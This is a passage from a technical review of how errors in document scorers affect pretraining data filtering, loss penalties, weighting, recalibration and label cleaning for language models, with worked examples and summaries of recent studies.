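In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) compared unlikelihood training with loss masking of whole sentences. They continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier scored each sentence of these documents from 0 to 1.

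They masked every sentence scoring above 0.0001 but penalized only those above 0.99. Penalizing sentences between the two thresholds had made the model slightly worse, which they attribute to penalizing being more sensitive than masking to false alarms.

Even with the strict cutoff, the penalty made the model worse at predicting nontoxic Reddit text. Perplexity on new text of this kind was 17.9 with the penalty, 17.4 with normal training on all the toxic sentences, and 17.1 with masking. On the broader pretraining text, perplexity was practically the same for all the methods, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

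Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushes the model away from anything that resembles Reddit. That could happen even with perfect labels, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of false alarms. A second experiment hints that label accuracy matters. They fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and penalized or masked only those authors' names, which are easy to label exactly. The penalized model answered 22% of questions fully correctly and the masked one 21%, so the penalty didn't reduce accuracy more than masking did. The penalized model also produced names less often (1.5% of answers, compared with 4.1%). But this was a short fine-tuning run on a different task.

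*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used a stronger penalty, gradient ascent, which raises the ordinary training loss on unwanted text. Unlikelihood training pushes a token's probability down less as the token becomes improbable, but gradient ascent keeps pushing, so text wrongly labeled as unwanted could do more harm.

They trained models with 113 million to about a billion parameters and, like Rathi and Radford, used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked documents by medical content with a classifier and removed the top 20% of the corpus, measured in tokens, from normal training. After every 50 normal training steps, they took one penalty step on documents from the top 5%. They therefore excluded the doubtful documents, those between the top 5% and the top 20%, without training the model against them.

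With the penalty, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the largest model back to an unfiltered model's loss on medical articles, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Both amounts are tiny compared with the pretraining data. The penalty also slightly increased the damage to the model's performance on biology. Its loss on correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 after filtering alone.

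The damage also depended on how the optimizer handled the penalty. Optimizers keep running averages of recent gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for normal and penalty steps. When they trained a 113-million-parameter model with shared averages, its loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, while its loss on general text hardly changed.

Glarou and Jaggi note that text wrongly included in the penalized set trains the model against useful content, but they did not vary the classifier's quality. Penalizing only individual tokens labeled medical preserved more of the model's biology knowledge but made the medical knowledge easier to recover. They suspect that noise in the token labels is partly responsible.

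Both studies support a much stricter cutoff for penalizing text than for removing it. If a strict cutoff on the example corpus had a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the penalty would apply to 10,000 harmful documents and 980 harmless ones, instead of 18,000 and 49,000 at the looser cutoff. The developer could still filter out or mask the documents between the two cutoffs.

### Limiting the effect of wrong weights

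No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have deliberately corrupted document scores and then used them to weight a pretraining corpus. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) weights the loss by domain, such as mathematics, using the current training loss, so it needs no document scorer. The case for the following remedies therefore rests mostly on the arithmetic above.

**Clipping** sets a maximum weight. Peng and colleagues clip because very large weights can make gradients explode. *ToReMi* (2025), which adjusts weights by topic during pretraining, also reports that a very high upper limit makes training unstable. In the batch of 100 texts at β = 0.1, a maximum weight of 3 would reduce the five overrated texts' share from 51% to 14% and raise the effective sample size from 18 to 86. However, clipping also limits the weight of truly excellent texts, and it does not help good texts that the scorer underrates.

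A larger β reduces the effects of labeling errors and of real differences between documents in the same proportion. The toxicity weights, for example, range only from 0.37 to 1, so the highest weight is less than three times the lowest.

**Rank-based weights** replace each score with the text's position in the ranking, so one extreme score can't produce an extreme weight. *DAiSy* (2026), a method that selects data during training, similarly fits its scorer to ranks rescaled to a normal distribution, because extreme raw scores can ruin the fit. However, ranks discard the distances between scores. Most documents in the example corpus are harmless and may have almost identical harm scores, yet ranking would spread them out. If ranks run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.5, a document at the 90th percentile gets five times the weight of one at the 10th, even if their scores differ by only 0.001. Ranking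 also doesn't correct the scorer's order, so a spam page with the top score still gets the largest weight.

**Shrinking** moves each score toward the mean according to how reliable the scorer is:

adjusted score = m + ρ × (R − m)

Here m is the mean score and ρ is the reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between texts. An error e then multiplies the weight by exp(ρe/β). With ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an error of 0.3 changes the weight by a factor of 4.5 instead of 20.

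If ρ is the same for every text, shrinking the scores is equivalent to dividing β by ρ. Shrinking is useful when reliability differs between groups. Suppose encyclopedia articles and forum posts both have a mean score of 0.5, but the reliability is 0.9 for articles and 0.3 for posts. A score of 0.8 shrinks to 0.77 for an article and 0.59 for a post. At β = 0.1, the article gets 15 times the weight of a text with the mean score, and the post gets 2.5 times.

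To estimate ρ, the developer can have people rate a random sample from each group on the scorer's scale, fit a straight line that predicts the ratings from the scores, and use its slope. The method requires labels from every group, and forum posts that really are good lose most of their advantage. Shrinking toward a group's mean score also preserves any bias shared by the whole group. If the scorer underrates all text in a dialect, for example, the developer should set m to the mean of the human ratings instead.

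## Testing a scorer by the models it produces

An audit measures how often a scorer disagrees with people, but for quality scores this error rate is only weakly linked to how good the resulting model is. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the project behind the DCLM dataset, compared quality filters with people's judgments of documents and concluded that these judgments had only limited value for finding good training text.

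### Why a perfect quality scorer can select unrepresentative text

Developers often train a quality scorer to tell a small reference set, such as a collection of good explanations, from ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what a perfect scorer of this kind would do. It gives document x the score:

p_ref(x) / [p_ref(x) + p_web(x)]

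Here p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of document x in the reference set and on the web. The ranking depends only on their ratio, so a document that is uncommon in the reference set can still score highly if it is much rarer on the web.

Suppose how-to guides make up 40% of the reference set and 20% of the web, while exam questions make up 10% of the reference set and 1% of the web. A scorer that makes no mistakes then gives guides 0.67 and exam questions 0.91. A developer who keeps the top-scoring 1% of the web gets only exam questions, although 90% of the reference set is something else.

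Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web text, using five reference sets in turn. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, generally rose as the selection became stricter. But for four of the five reference sets, the models' loss on the reference set fell and then rose. For at least two of them, a strict enough selection made the model worse at predicting the reference set than a model trained on unfiltered text.

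ARC-Easy was the exception. When the researchers used its questions as the reference set, stricter selection improved both the loss on the questions and the accuracy of the answers.

They also report that filtered text can be better than the reference set. They selected the top 20% of web text by similarity to OpenOrca, a collection of chatbot answers, and a model trained on this selection reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the selection as a new reference set, and a model trained on the top 1% of web text by the new score reached 53.8%. The improvement is less surprising given that the new reference set was itself filtered web text and the second model benefited from a much stricter selection.

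### Different scorers, similar models

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, compared scorers for text in many languages. They built two of these scorers by translating about 5 million web documents into English and scoring the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM scorers. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. With each scorer, they kept the top 10% of documents in each language it covered. Average accuracy over nine tests was:

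| Scorer | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.52% | 44.00% | 52.85% |
| Separate scorers for 20 languages | 40.94% | 44.96% | 53.02% |
| One multilingual scorer from earlier work | 41.21% | 45.06% | 53.36% |
| Adapted from FineWeb-Edu | 41.41% | 45.01% | 53.19% |
| Adapted from DCLM | 40.87% | 45.28% | 53.44% |

Filtering helped at every size, but the filtered models differed from each other by at most 0.54 points. The best scorer for the smallest size was not the best for the two larger sizes. The smallest models were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, while the larger ones started from existing models and trained on another 50 or 63 billion. The largest had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, so no scorer could have changed it much.

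Turki and colleagues found that a scorer can work on a language it wasn't trained on. They trained models with a billion parameters on 103 billion tokens of French web text. The models averaged 41.5% accuracy when the text was filtered by a scorer trained on Nordic languages, compared with 40.9% for a French scorer and 39.5% for no filter.

The Nordic scorer's lead of 0.62 points is too small to mean much. In French, changing the random seed for a scorer's training sample shifted average accuracy by 0.8 points. Most of the lead also comes from one test of regional knowledge, INCLUDE. Without it, the lead shrinks to 0.16 points.

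Both studies rank scorers by the models they produce but don't relate the results to the scorers' error rates. They show that several reasonable scorers are hard to tell apart, but they don't show that errors are harmless. Larger differences in quality are easy to detect. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on only English labels and used it to sort text in other languages. A model with 1.3 billion parameters was about 6% more accurate when trained on the highest-scoring text than on the lowest-scoring text.

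### A medical filter in which accuracy mattered

Rathi and Radford found a closer link between classifier accuracy and results when they removed medical knowledge. In the comparison mentioned earlier, where every classifier removed the same share of tokens, the more accurate classifiers were generally better filters. The six classifiers had F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.89 on web text, and the language models had up to 521 million parameters.

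Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, instead of single tokens, were slightly less accurate at labeling tokens and made slightly worse filters.

However, part of this link may come from how they measured success. They labeled the classifiers' training tokens with a procedure based on another language model's internal features, then used the same procedure to remove unrelated tokens from the texts on which they measured loss. If the procedure misses some kind of medical vocabulary, the classifiers learn to miss it too, and the test texts leave it out. Their exam questions and written answers provide a more independent check, but only for the 1.8-billion-parameter models, not for the comparison of six classifiers.

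### Possible reasons for the difference

The most convincing explanation is that the medical label matches the developer's goal more closely than the quality score does. A token labeled medical usually contributes to medical knowledge, which the filter is supposed to prevent. A high quality score means a document resembles a reference set, but the developer wants a model that answers questions well. The ARC-Easy result supports this explanation, because the reference set and the test were the same in that case and the two measures improved together.

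*MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a language model for small devices, tries to close this gap through its choice of training examples for the scorer. It assumes that text which improves a language model will also make good positive examples for the scorer. This moves the label closer to the goal, although the scorer can still learn the wrong features from those examples.

Accuracy also gives every document the same weight. In the example corpus, correcting 10,000 false alarms on weather reports would raise the scorer's accuracy from 94.9% to 95.9%, while catching 500 more sets of weapons instructions would raise it to only 94.95%. The second improvement would probably change the model more, because the web has plenty of other weather reports. When a developer keeps only the top 10% of documents by quality, many errors have no effect, since a scorer that confuses a poor page with a terrible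 one still leaves both out.

Lost diversity could also outweigh the benefit of better labels. When Turki and colleagues kept 15% of French text instead of 10% with the same multilingual scorer, average accuracy rose from 40.6% to 42.1%. That 1.5-point gain is larger than the 1.1-point gap between the best and worst of the six scorers they compared at 10%. Nait Saada and colleagues saw accuracy dip when they selected too strictly with a mathematical reference set, probably because the selection became too specialized. A medical filter can cause the same problem, although its developer wants to remove one of the subjects.

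Chance alone could explain the ranking of the multilingual scorers. Suppose one scorer is better by 0.5 points, and chance shifts each model's average by a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The worse scorer would come out ahead 24% of the time with one model per scorer, and 6% of the time with five. A developer would need about 16 models per scorer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

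But Nait Saada and colleagues found, across several reference sets, that accuracy and loss on the reference set improved and worsened separately. A mismatch between label and goal explains these results better than noise, which can't easily account for them.

### Evaluating a model with the scorer that filtered its data

Using the same scorer to filter the corpus and test the model can give a misleading result, because any kind of harm the scorer misses stays in the corpus and also goes undetected in the test. Korbak and colleagues, for example, scored their models' samples with the same classifiers and detectors that had labeled the training text.

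Suppose the scorer for the example corpus always makes the same mistake on the same kind of text. An ideal model trained on the whole corpus produces text that the scorer flags 6.7% of the time. An ideal model trained on only the accepted documents produces only text that the scorer accepts, so the flagged share falls to zero. This makes the filter look perfect even though 0.21% of the model's output is still harmful. Of the 6.7-point drop, 4.9 points come from harmless text that the model no longer writes.

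A second scorer with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would flag 5.2% of the filtered model's output. This figure is less misleading but still hard to interpret, because harmful text has fallen by 89% and the flagged share by only 23%. Only 3.7% of the flagged output would be harmful, compared with 27% before filtering, and the rest would be false alarms.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem with real models. After strong measures to reduce toxicity, human raters often disagreed with high automatic toxicity scores. The measures also made the models worse at handling text about marginalized groups or in their dialects, and a falling toxicity score doesn't show this. We should expect some disagreement between people and any imperfect scorer once toxic text becomes rare, so human ratings are most necessary when the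 filter seems to work best.

Using a different scorer isn't enough if both scorers learned from similar labels. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Three educational-quality scorers all gave the rewrites higher scores on average. With FineWeb-Edu's scorer, the mean rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5. At a cutoff of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted, depending on the scorer.

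All three scorers use the same embedding model and were trained on language models' ratings. A developer who checked one against another would therefore miss the bias toward Wikipedia's style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked people to rate 100 documents with FineWeb-Edu's rubric. These ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's. The sample favored documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary web text. Still, the gap suggests that some of the error was already in the labels.

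Benchmarks are more informative for testing a quality scorer if they played no part in building it. Turki and colleagues trained their French scorer to recognize good text partly from INCLUDE and translated MMLU questions, then tested the resulting models on INCLUDE and MMLU. Higher scores on these tests may mean that the scorer found more text resembling the tests, rather than text that is better in general.

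### A test with deliberate errors

A developer can learn more about errors by adding known ones and training a model on the result. The test compares six versions of a filtered corpus:

1. **Real decisions:** apply the scorer at the planned cutoff.
2. **Random flips:** make three versions in which 1%, 5% and 10% of the decisions to accept or reject a document are reversed at random.
3. **One systematic error:** make a version in which the filter accepts all the harmful documents on one subject.
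4. **Random removal:** ignore the scores and remove as many documents as the real filter does.

The developer trains a small model on each version, then repeats the set with at least five random seeds. Each seed should redraw the flips, the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Within a set, the models should share starting weights, which removes one source of variation from the comparison. An independent scorer and human raters then evaluate the models' output, with no indication of which version each model was trained on.

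For the example corpus, random flips change the errors as follows:

| Decisions flipped | Missed documents | False alarms | Harmful share of accepted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 49,000 | 0.21% |
| 1% | 2,160 | 57,820 | 0.23% |
| 5% | 2,800 | 93,100 | 0.31% |
| 10% | 3,600 | 137,200 | 0.43% |

Most flips turn accepted harmless documents into false alarms. To measure the effect of misses alone, a developer would need to run another series that flips only rejected harmful documents. Identifying those documents requires human labels or a reliable judge. Rathi and Radford didn't separate the two kinds of error when they flipped medical labels.

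The systematic version should have about as many misses as one of the random versions. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful documents on each of 20 subjects, and the scorer catches 900 on each. Accepting those 900 on one subject raises the total number of misses from 2,000 to 2,900, close to the 2,800 in the 5% version. If both versions also reject the same harmless documents, almost the only difference between them is whether the extra misses are concentrated on one subject.

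All the models should train on the same amount of text, with the same number of passes. Otherwise, the results would mix the effect of wrong decisions with the effect of having less text. The 10% version accepts only 846,400 documents, so the developer can draw a random sample of that size from the documents each of the other versions accepts.

The test takes little computation when the models are small. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, so training 30 models (six versions with five seeds each) takes 3.6 × 10¹⁹. That is about 6% of the computation needed to train one model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

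### Reading the results

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Real decisions reduce harm no more than random removal does | The scorer's labels don't match the goal, or the test can't detect the difference |
| Harm rises steadily from 0% to 10% flips | Misses matter at this scale, so higher recall should help |
| Harm is similar in the systematic and 5% versions on average, but much higher on the affected subject | The average hides clustered errors |
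| Real decisions lower general ability more than random removal does | The scorer's own false alarms cluster on useful text, or the harmful text also taught something useful |
| The original scorer finds almost no harm, but people do | The filter and the test share a blind spot |
| The order of the versions changes from seed to seed | Random variation is larger than the effect |

The 1% version adds only 160 missed documents, an increase of 8%. If harm jumps sharply at 1% and then stays flat, the most likely cause is noise, and the developer should run more seeds before drawing a conclusion. A flat result is evidence that the model tolerates errors only if the same test can detect the much larger difference between real decisions and random removal.

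The measure needs to suit small models. Rathi and Radford tried multiple-choice medical questions on their smaller models, but even the unfiltered models were too weak to show whether filtering had worked. A developer can measure loss separately for each harmful subject, on texts that people have checked. This should reveal the systematic error well before the model can answer questions about the subject. For toxicity, the developer needs to look at generated text, since a model can predict insults well without tending to produce them.

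The same design works for other uses of scores. In conditional training, the developer flips tags and keeps the text. For a weighting method, the developer adds errors to the scores before computing the weights, because weights can be wrong by varying amounts. Random removal doesn't make sense as a control in either case, so the developer should shuffle the tags or scores among the documents instead.

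### What small models can't show

Tests on small models may miss an effect. Sabolčec and colleagues compared their multilingual scorer with a version that had learned only from English text. Models with 1 billion parameters did about equally well on the INCLUDE benchmark whichever scorer had selected their training data. At 8 billion parameters, training on the English-only scorer's selection gave a score of 59.3% on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, compared with 61.6% for the multilingual scorer's selection. The researchers had left CulturalBench out for smaller models because their scores fluctuated too much. The gap could therefore come from the different test rather than the larger model, but a developer who tested only small models wouldn't have seen it.

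Short training runs can also exaggerate an effect. Seto and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on a mix of high-quality and low-quality English text. After about 31 billion tokens, accuracy was 2 to 2.5 points lower than with high-quality text alone. After about 210 billion tokens, the gap was within a point. This fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that the best filter depends on how much computation goes into training.

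Nait Saada and colleagues are more optimistic about small models. They call dataset A cleaner than dataset B if a model trained on A has a lower loss on B than a model trained on B itself. They scrambled the words in different shares of documents and found that these comparisons mostly agreed across models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. But scrambled text is an easy case, and when they compared datasets by quality score instead, the higher-scoring data wasn't cleaner by this definition. The result therefore gives little reason to trust a small model's ranking of quality scorers.

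A developer can check whether missed harmful documents matter more in larger models by running the test at three or more model sizes, with the same missed documents and more harmless text for the larger models. If the gap between the systematic version and real decisions widens as models grow, the result from the smallest model understates the risk. A constant gap is some reassurance, but only for sizes close to those tested.

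## Reducing errors in the scores

If tests show that scoring errors damage the model, the developer can reduce the errors before changing how training uses the scores. The remedy that takes the least work is to reuse the labels from the audit.

### Recalibrating with the audit labels

The developer fits a curve that turns each raw score into the share of harmful documents that people found at that score. A common version, Platt scaling, has two parameters, a and b:

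log(corrected odds) = a + b × log(raw odds)

Setting a to −log 49 and b to 1 divides all the odds by 49, as in the earlier example. Fitting b as well corrects a scorer whose scores are too extreme or not extreme enough. The developer should weight the labels as in the audit and set some aside to check the new curve.

This takes almost no computation and helps a developer choose a cutoff or compute weights. But the ranking stays the same, so a filter that rejects the top 67,000 documents will reject the same ones as before.

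Fitting a separate calibration curve to each group can change the ranking of documents. In the earlier bin with a score of 0.3, 10% of the medical pages and 50% of the forum posts are harmful. If the bin holds 1,000 of each, a filter with a cutoff of 0.2 rejects all 2,000. After recalibration by group, the medical pages score 0.1 and the forum posts 0.5, so the filter rejects only the posts. It now keeps 900 harmless medical pages, but also 100 harmful ones. This is a net improvement if keeping a harmful document is four times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, which is the ratio that a cutoff of 0.2 implies. However, each group needs its own labels, and the scores still don't separate the harmful medical pages in the bin from the harmless ones.

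### Sending documents to a stronger scorer

A stronger scorer can correct individual mistakes, but to save computation, developers usually run it only on documents that a cheaper scorer selects.

Suppose the second scorer has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% on whatever it reads, and its decision is final. On the example corpus, the results depend on which documents it reads:

| Documents the second scorer reads | Number read | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
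|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% | 49,000 | 27% |
| Rejected documents | 67,000 | 85.5% | 2,450 | 87% |
| Rejected documents and 33,000 just below the cutoff | 100,000 | 94% | 4,010 | 82% |
| All documents | 1,000,000 | 95% | 49,000 | 28% |

Using a second scorer to check only the 67,000 rejected documents more than triples precision, with 6.7% of the work of reading everything. But it can't catch the 2,000 harmful documents that the first scorer accepted. Recall falls, because the second scorer wrongly clears 900 of the 18,000 harmful documents that the first one caught. The weak filter that O'Brien and colleagues built has the same limit, since its recall can't exceed that of its blocklist.

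To raise recall, the second scorer also has to read accepted documents. The third row assumes, as in the earlier audit example, that 1,800 of the 2,000 missed documents score just below the cutoff. If only 1,000 do, recall is just above 90%, because the second scorer's own misses cancel nearly all the gain.

Quality filters have the same problem in reverse, since a good document that the first scorer rejects never reaches the second. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a language model, describes two classifiers, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on several hundred thousand documents labeled by a large language model. The two had similar classification scores but ranked documents very differently, especially those that the larger one scored above 0.8. Adding these documents to the corpus gave the most consistent benchmark gains, so the smaller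 classifier had evidently rejected valuable text.

Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The developers instead built a series of filters whose early stages reject as few relevant documents as possible. Together, the filters keep about 95% of the relevant documents and use less than a tenth of that computation.

The figures for the example corpus also assume that the second scorer's mistakes are independent of the first's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It compares language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, at rating text against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at a high effort setting, and using the two kinds of judge in sequence brought only small gains. The paper cautions that the two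 decision models it tested are too few to generalize from. Confident errors are a particular problem for a second pass that reads only documents near the cutoff, because it never reads the documents that the first scorer got badly wrong.

### Combining scorers

A developer can also run two scorers on every document and combine their decisions. A union rejects a document if either scorer rejects it, as in the method with the warning tag. An intersection rejects a document only if both scorers do, which reduces false alarms but adds misses.

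The earlier figure of 99% recall for a union of two scorers with 90% recall each depends on independent errors. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of harmful documents that both scorers miss is:

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

The same formula with 0.05 in place of 0.1 gives the share of harmless documents that both wrongly reject. For the example corpus, the results are approximately:

| Correlation of errors | Union, missed documents | Union, false alarms | Intersection, missed documents | Intersection, false alarms |
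|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 95,600 | 3,800 | 2,500 |
| 0.21 | 580 | 85,800 | 3,420 | 12,200 |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 72,300 | 2,900 | 25,700 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 49,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 |

A correlation of 0.21 nearly triples the number of documents that the union misses. At 0.5, the second scorer is hardly worth running, because a single scorer at the middle cutoff in the earlier table does about as well with half the computation. That single scorer missed 1,000 documents and produced 78,400 false alarms.

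The value of 0.21 comes from real judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it as the average correlation between the errors of ten language models used as judges. They calculate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for averaging n equally correlated errors gives the same result:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

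By this formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could never provide more information than 1/0.21, or about 4.8, independent judges.

Choosing more accurate judges doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate models they tested, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more correlated errors among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Anyone combining scorers should therefore look for ones with different base models and training labels, and measure how correlated their errors are on audited documents before relying on a union.

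Averaging the scores is a compromise between the two rules, and it requires both scorers to use the same scale. It suits quality scores because their random errors partly cancel. In the earlier model, quality scores had a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, and the top-scoring 10% of documents averaged 1.23 standard deviations above the mean in true quality. Averaging the scores from two such scorers raises this to 1.42 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.31 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. For harm scores, averaging can cancel a correct warning. If one scorer detects a coded recipe for a weapon and gives it 0.9, and the other gives it 0.02, the average is 0.46.

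For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues gave each document the highest of three quality scores, so a document is accepted if any of the scorers accepts it. Two of the scorers used the same embedding model and the same 460,000 documents, but their ratings came from different language models, Mistral and Nemotron. The third was the DCLM scorer.

They trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, using the text that each scorer rated high quality. Their average covers nine tests, including Social IQA, which tests reasoning about social situations.

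| Scorer | Share of tokens rated high quality | Average of nine tests | Average without Social IQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Mistral's ratings | 9% | 58.1% | 59.6% |
| Trained on Nemotron's ratings | 14% | 58.0% | 61.0% |
| DCLM | 11% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Highest of the three | 25% | 59.4% | 61.1% |

The combination has the best average, but its lead over DCLM depends entirely on Social IQA. The DCLM and Nemotron models scored about 34% on that test, compared with 46% for the other two. Each question has three possible answers, so 34% is close to guessing, and a failure that large on one test probably has little to do with data quality. The main benefit of the combination is therefore that it accepted more than twice as much text as DCLM's scorer without clearly making the model worse. Su and colleagues tried only this way of combining scorers, so the experiment doesn't show whether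 averaging the scores would have worked better.

### Finding wrong labels in the scorer's training sample

None of these remedies removes errors that all the scorers learned from their labels. To find such errors, a developer can use confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed for labeled datasets in general. For a harm scorer's training sample, it works like this:

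1. Split the sample into four parts. Train the scorer on three of them and have it predict the labels of the fourth. Repeat this until every text has a prediction from a scorer that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the texts that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Count a text as likely harmful if its probability of harm reaches the harmful threshold, and as likely harmless if its probability of being harmless reaches the harmless threshold. If it reaches both, choose the more probable class. If it reaches neither, leave it out.
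4. Scale the counts so that they add up to the number of texts with each label.
5. Remove or recheck the texts whose likely class differs from their label.

Suppose the thresholds are 60% for harmful and 95% for harmless. A text labeled harmless with a 70% probability of harm counts as likely harmful. A text with a 30% probability of harm reaches neither threshold, so the method ignores it. Separate thresholds matter because a scorer may give low probabilities to a rare class even when it is right.

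For a sample of 10,000 texts, the counts might look like this, with the scaled counts in parentheses:

| Raters' label | Likely harmful | Likely harmless | Texts with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 480 (800) | 120 (200) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 90 (135) | 5,910 (8,865) | 9,000 |

The method flags 210 texts and estimates that 335 labels are wrong. According to the scaled counts, the sample contains 935 harmful texts, and raters labeled 135 of them (14%) harmless. They also labeled 200 of the 9,065 harmless texts (2%) harmful. The corrected loss described earlier requires these two error rates, and a developer can use this method to estimate them without collecting new labels.

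Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on photographs after deliberately flipping 20% of the labels. The method found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, but about a third of the labels it flagged were correct. They also applied a variant to ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and had people check 500 of the flagged images. Only 58% had any problem, and the problems included overlapping classes and photographs that showed several objects.

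They also tested the method on text, using Amazon reviews labeled by star rating. On a sample of a million reviews with an estimated 24% of wrong labels, a simple classifier reached 86.3% accuracy after 20 passes over the data. It reached 89.8% when they removed about 246,000 flagged reviews before training. After 50 passes, the accuracies were 84.4% and 90.1%. The gap widened because the classifier trained on the full sample had begun to memorize wrong labels. However, the test favors the method because, to get so many wrong labels, the researchers had filled the sample with reviews that variants of the method had already flagged in the full dataset.

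Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a text's true class, so it can fail on systematic errors. In the earlier example, raters wrongly marked 500 of 600 harmless texts about sex education as harmful. A scorer trained on three quarters of the sample learns the same mistake and predicts "harmful" for such texts in the remaining quarter. The method would then leave the 500 wrong labels in place and might flag the 100 correct ones as errors.

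Automatic removal can also discard difficult texts with correct labels. *Self-Filtering* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for a related approach that keeps only examples a model fits easily. Examples near the boundary between two classes are hard to fit, so they look mislabeled, although a classifier needs them to learn where the boundary lies. For a harm scorer, these might include a toxicology lecture or a novel with a racist narrator. Having people recheck the flagged texts is safer than deleting them, and in the example there are only 210.

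### Label cleaning on three Russian datasets

Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, tested whether deleting flagged examples improves a text classifier. Despite the title, they didn't pretrain language models on filtered text. They fine-tuned a Russian version of BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on three datasets. Their control was to remove the same number of examples at random. F1, averaged over the classes, was:

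| Dataset | Training examples | Removed by confident learning | F1, all examples | F1, after confident learning | F1, after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts | 49,123 | 3.75% | 0.9353 | 0.9320 | 0.9325 |
| Acceptability of sentences | 8,524 | 18.4% | 0.6635 | 0.6262 | 0.6096 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 2,337 | 35.5% | 0.6444 | 0.6578 | 0.5230 |

Removing flagged examples helped only on the smallest dataset, where the method flagged more than a third of the examples. It made almost no difference on the largest dataset. The paper concludes that targeted removal beat random removal on every dataset, but confident learning scored 0.0005 lower than random removal on the largest.

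Another method, dataset cartography, trains one model for ten passes over the data and removes examples to whose labels the model consistently assigns low probability. This removed 9% to 14% of each dataset, and training on the remaining examples never gave better results than training on all of them. On the smallest dataset, it left F1 unchanged at 0.644, while removing the same number of examples at random lowered it to 0.585.

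The gain on the smallest dataset is weak evidence. Its test set has about 290 examples, so an improvement of 0.013 corresponds to roughly four more correct answers. Shevchenko and Bruches ran each experiment with a single random seed and did not have anyone check whether the flagged labels were wrong. The comparison with random removal on this dataset is more convincing because the difference is ten times as large. It suggests that the flagged examples were less useful for training than average.

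In the data on sentence acceptability, 1,289 of the 1,567 examples that confident learning removed were labeled "unacceptable", the rarer class. A developer who deletes flagged texts from a sample with few harmful examples could likewise lose many of the harmful ones, and the harm scorer's recall could fall.

### Labeling smaller units and training a stronger scorer

Better scorers also need labels for the same unit of text that the filter removes. *FLUX* (2026), a pipeline for cleaning web text, removes single lines where it can, to keep the good text around them. A scorer can learn to judge single lines or tokens, but people rarely label units that small.

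Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to label single tokens. They collected about 600 of its features that respond to medical content and labeled a token medical if at least two of them responded strongly. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens if any of these features responded to them, even weakly, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" instead of only "catheter".

They also tried a simpler way to get labels, in which a language model judged whole documents or sentences and every token got the label of the text it came from. Many of these labels are wrong, because a medical article also contains many ordinary words. But the resulting token classifiers were only slightly worse, probably because ordinary words also occur in nonmedical texts, so their wrong labels partly cancel out. When the classifiers were used as filters, their disadvantage was greater for larger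 language models.

A further experiment tested whether a strong scorer can become more accurate than the weak scorer that supplies its labels. The weak scorer, based on a language model with 13 million parameters, trained on up to half of the original labels. It then labeled the other half of the sample, and the strong scorer, based on a 224-million-parameter model, trained on those labels. The strong scorer became more accurate than the weak one when both scored tokens, but it was consistently worse when both scored whole documents.

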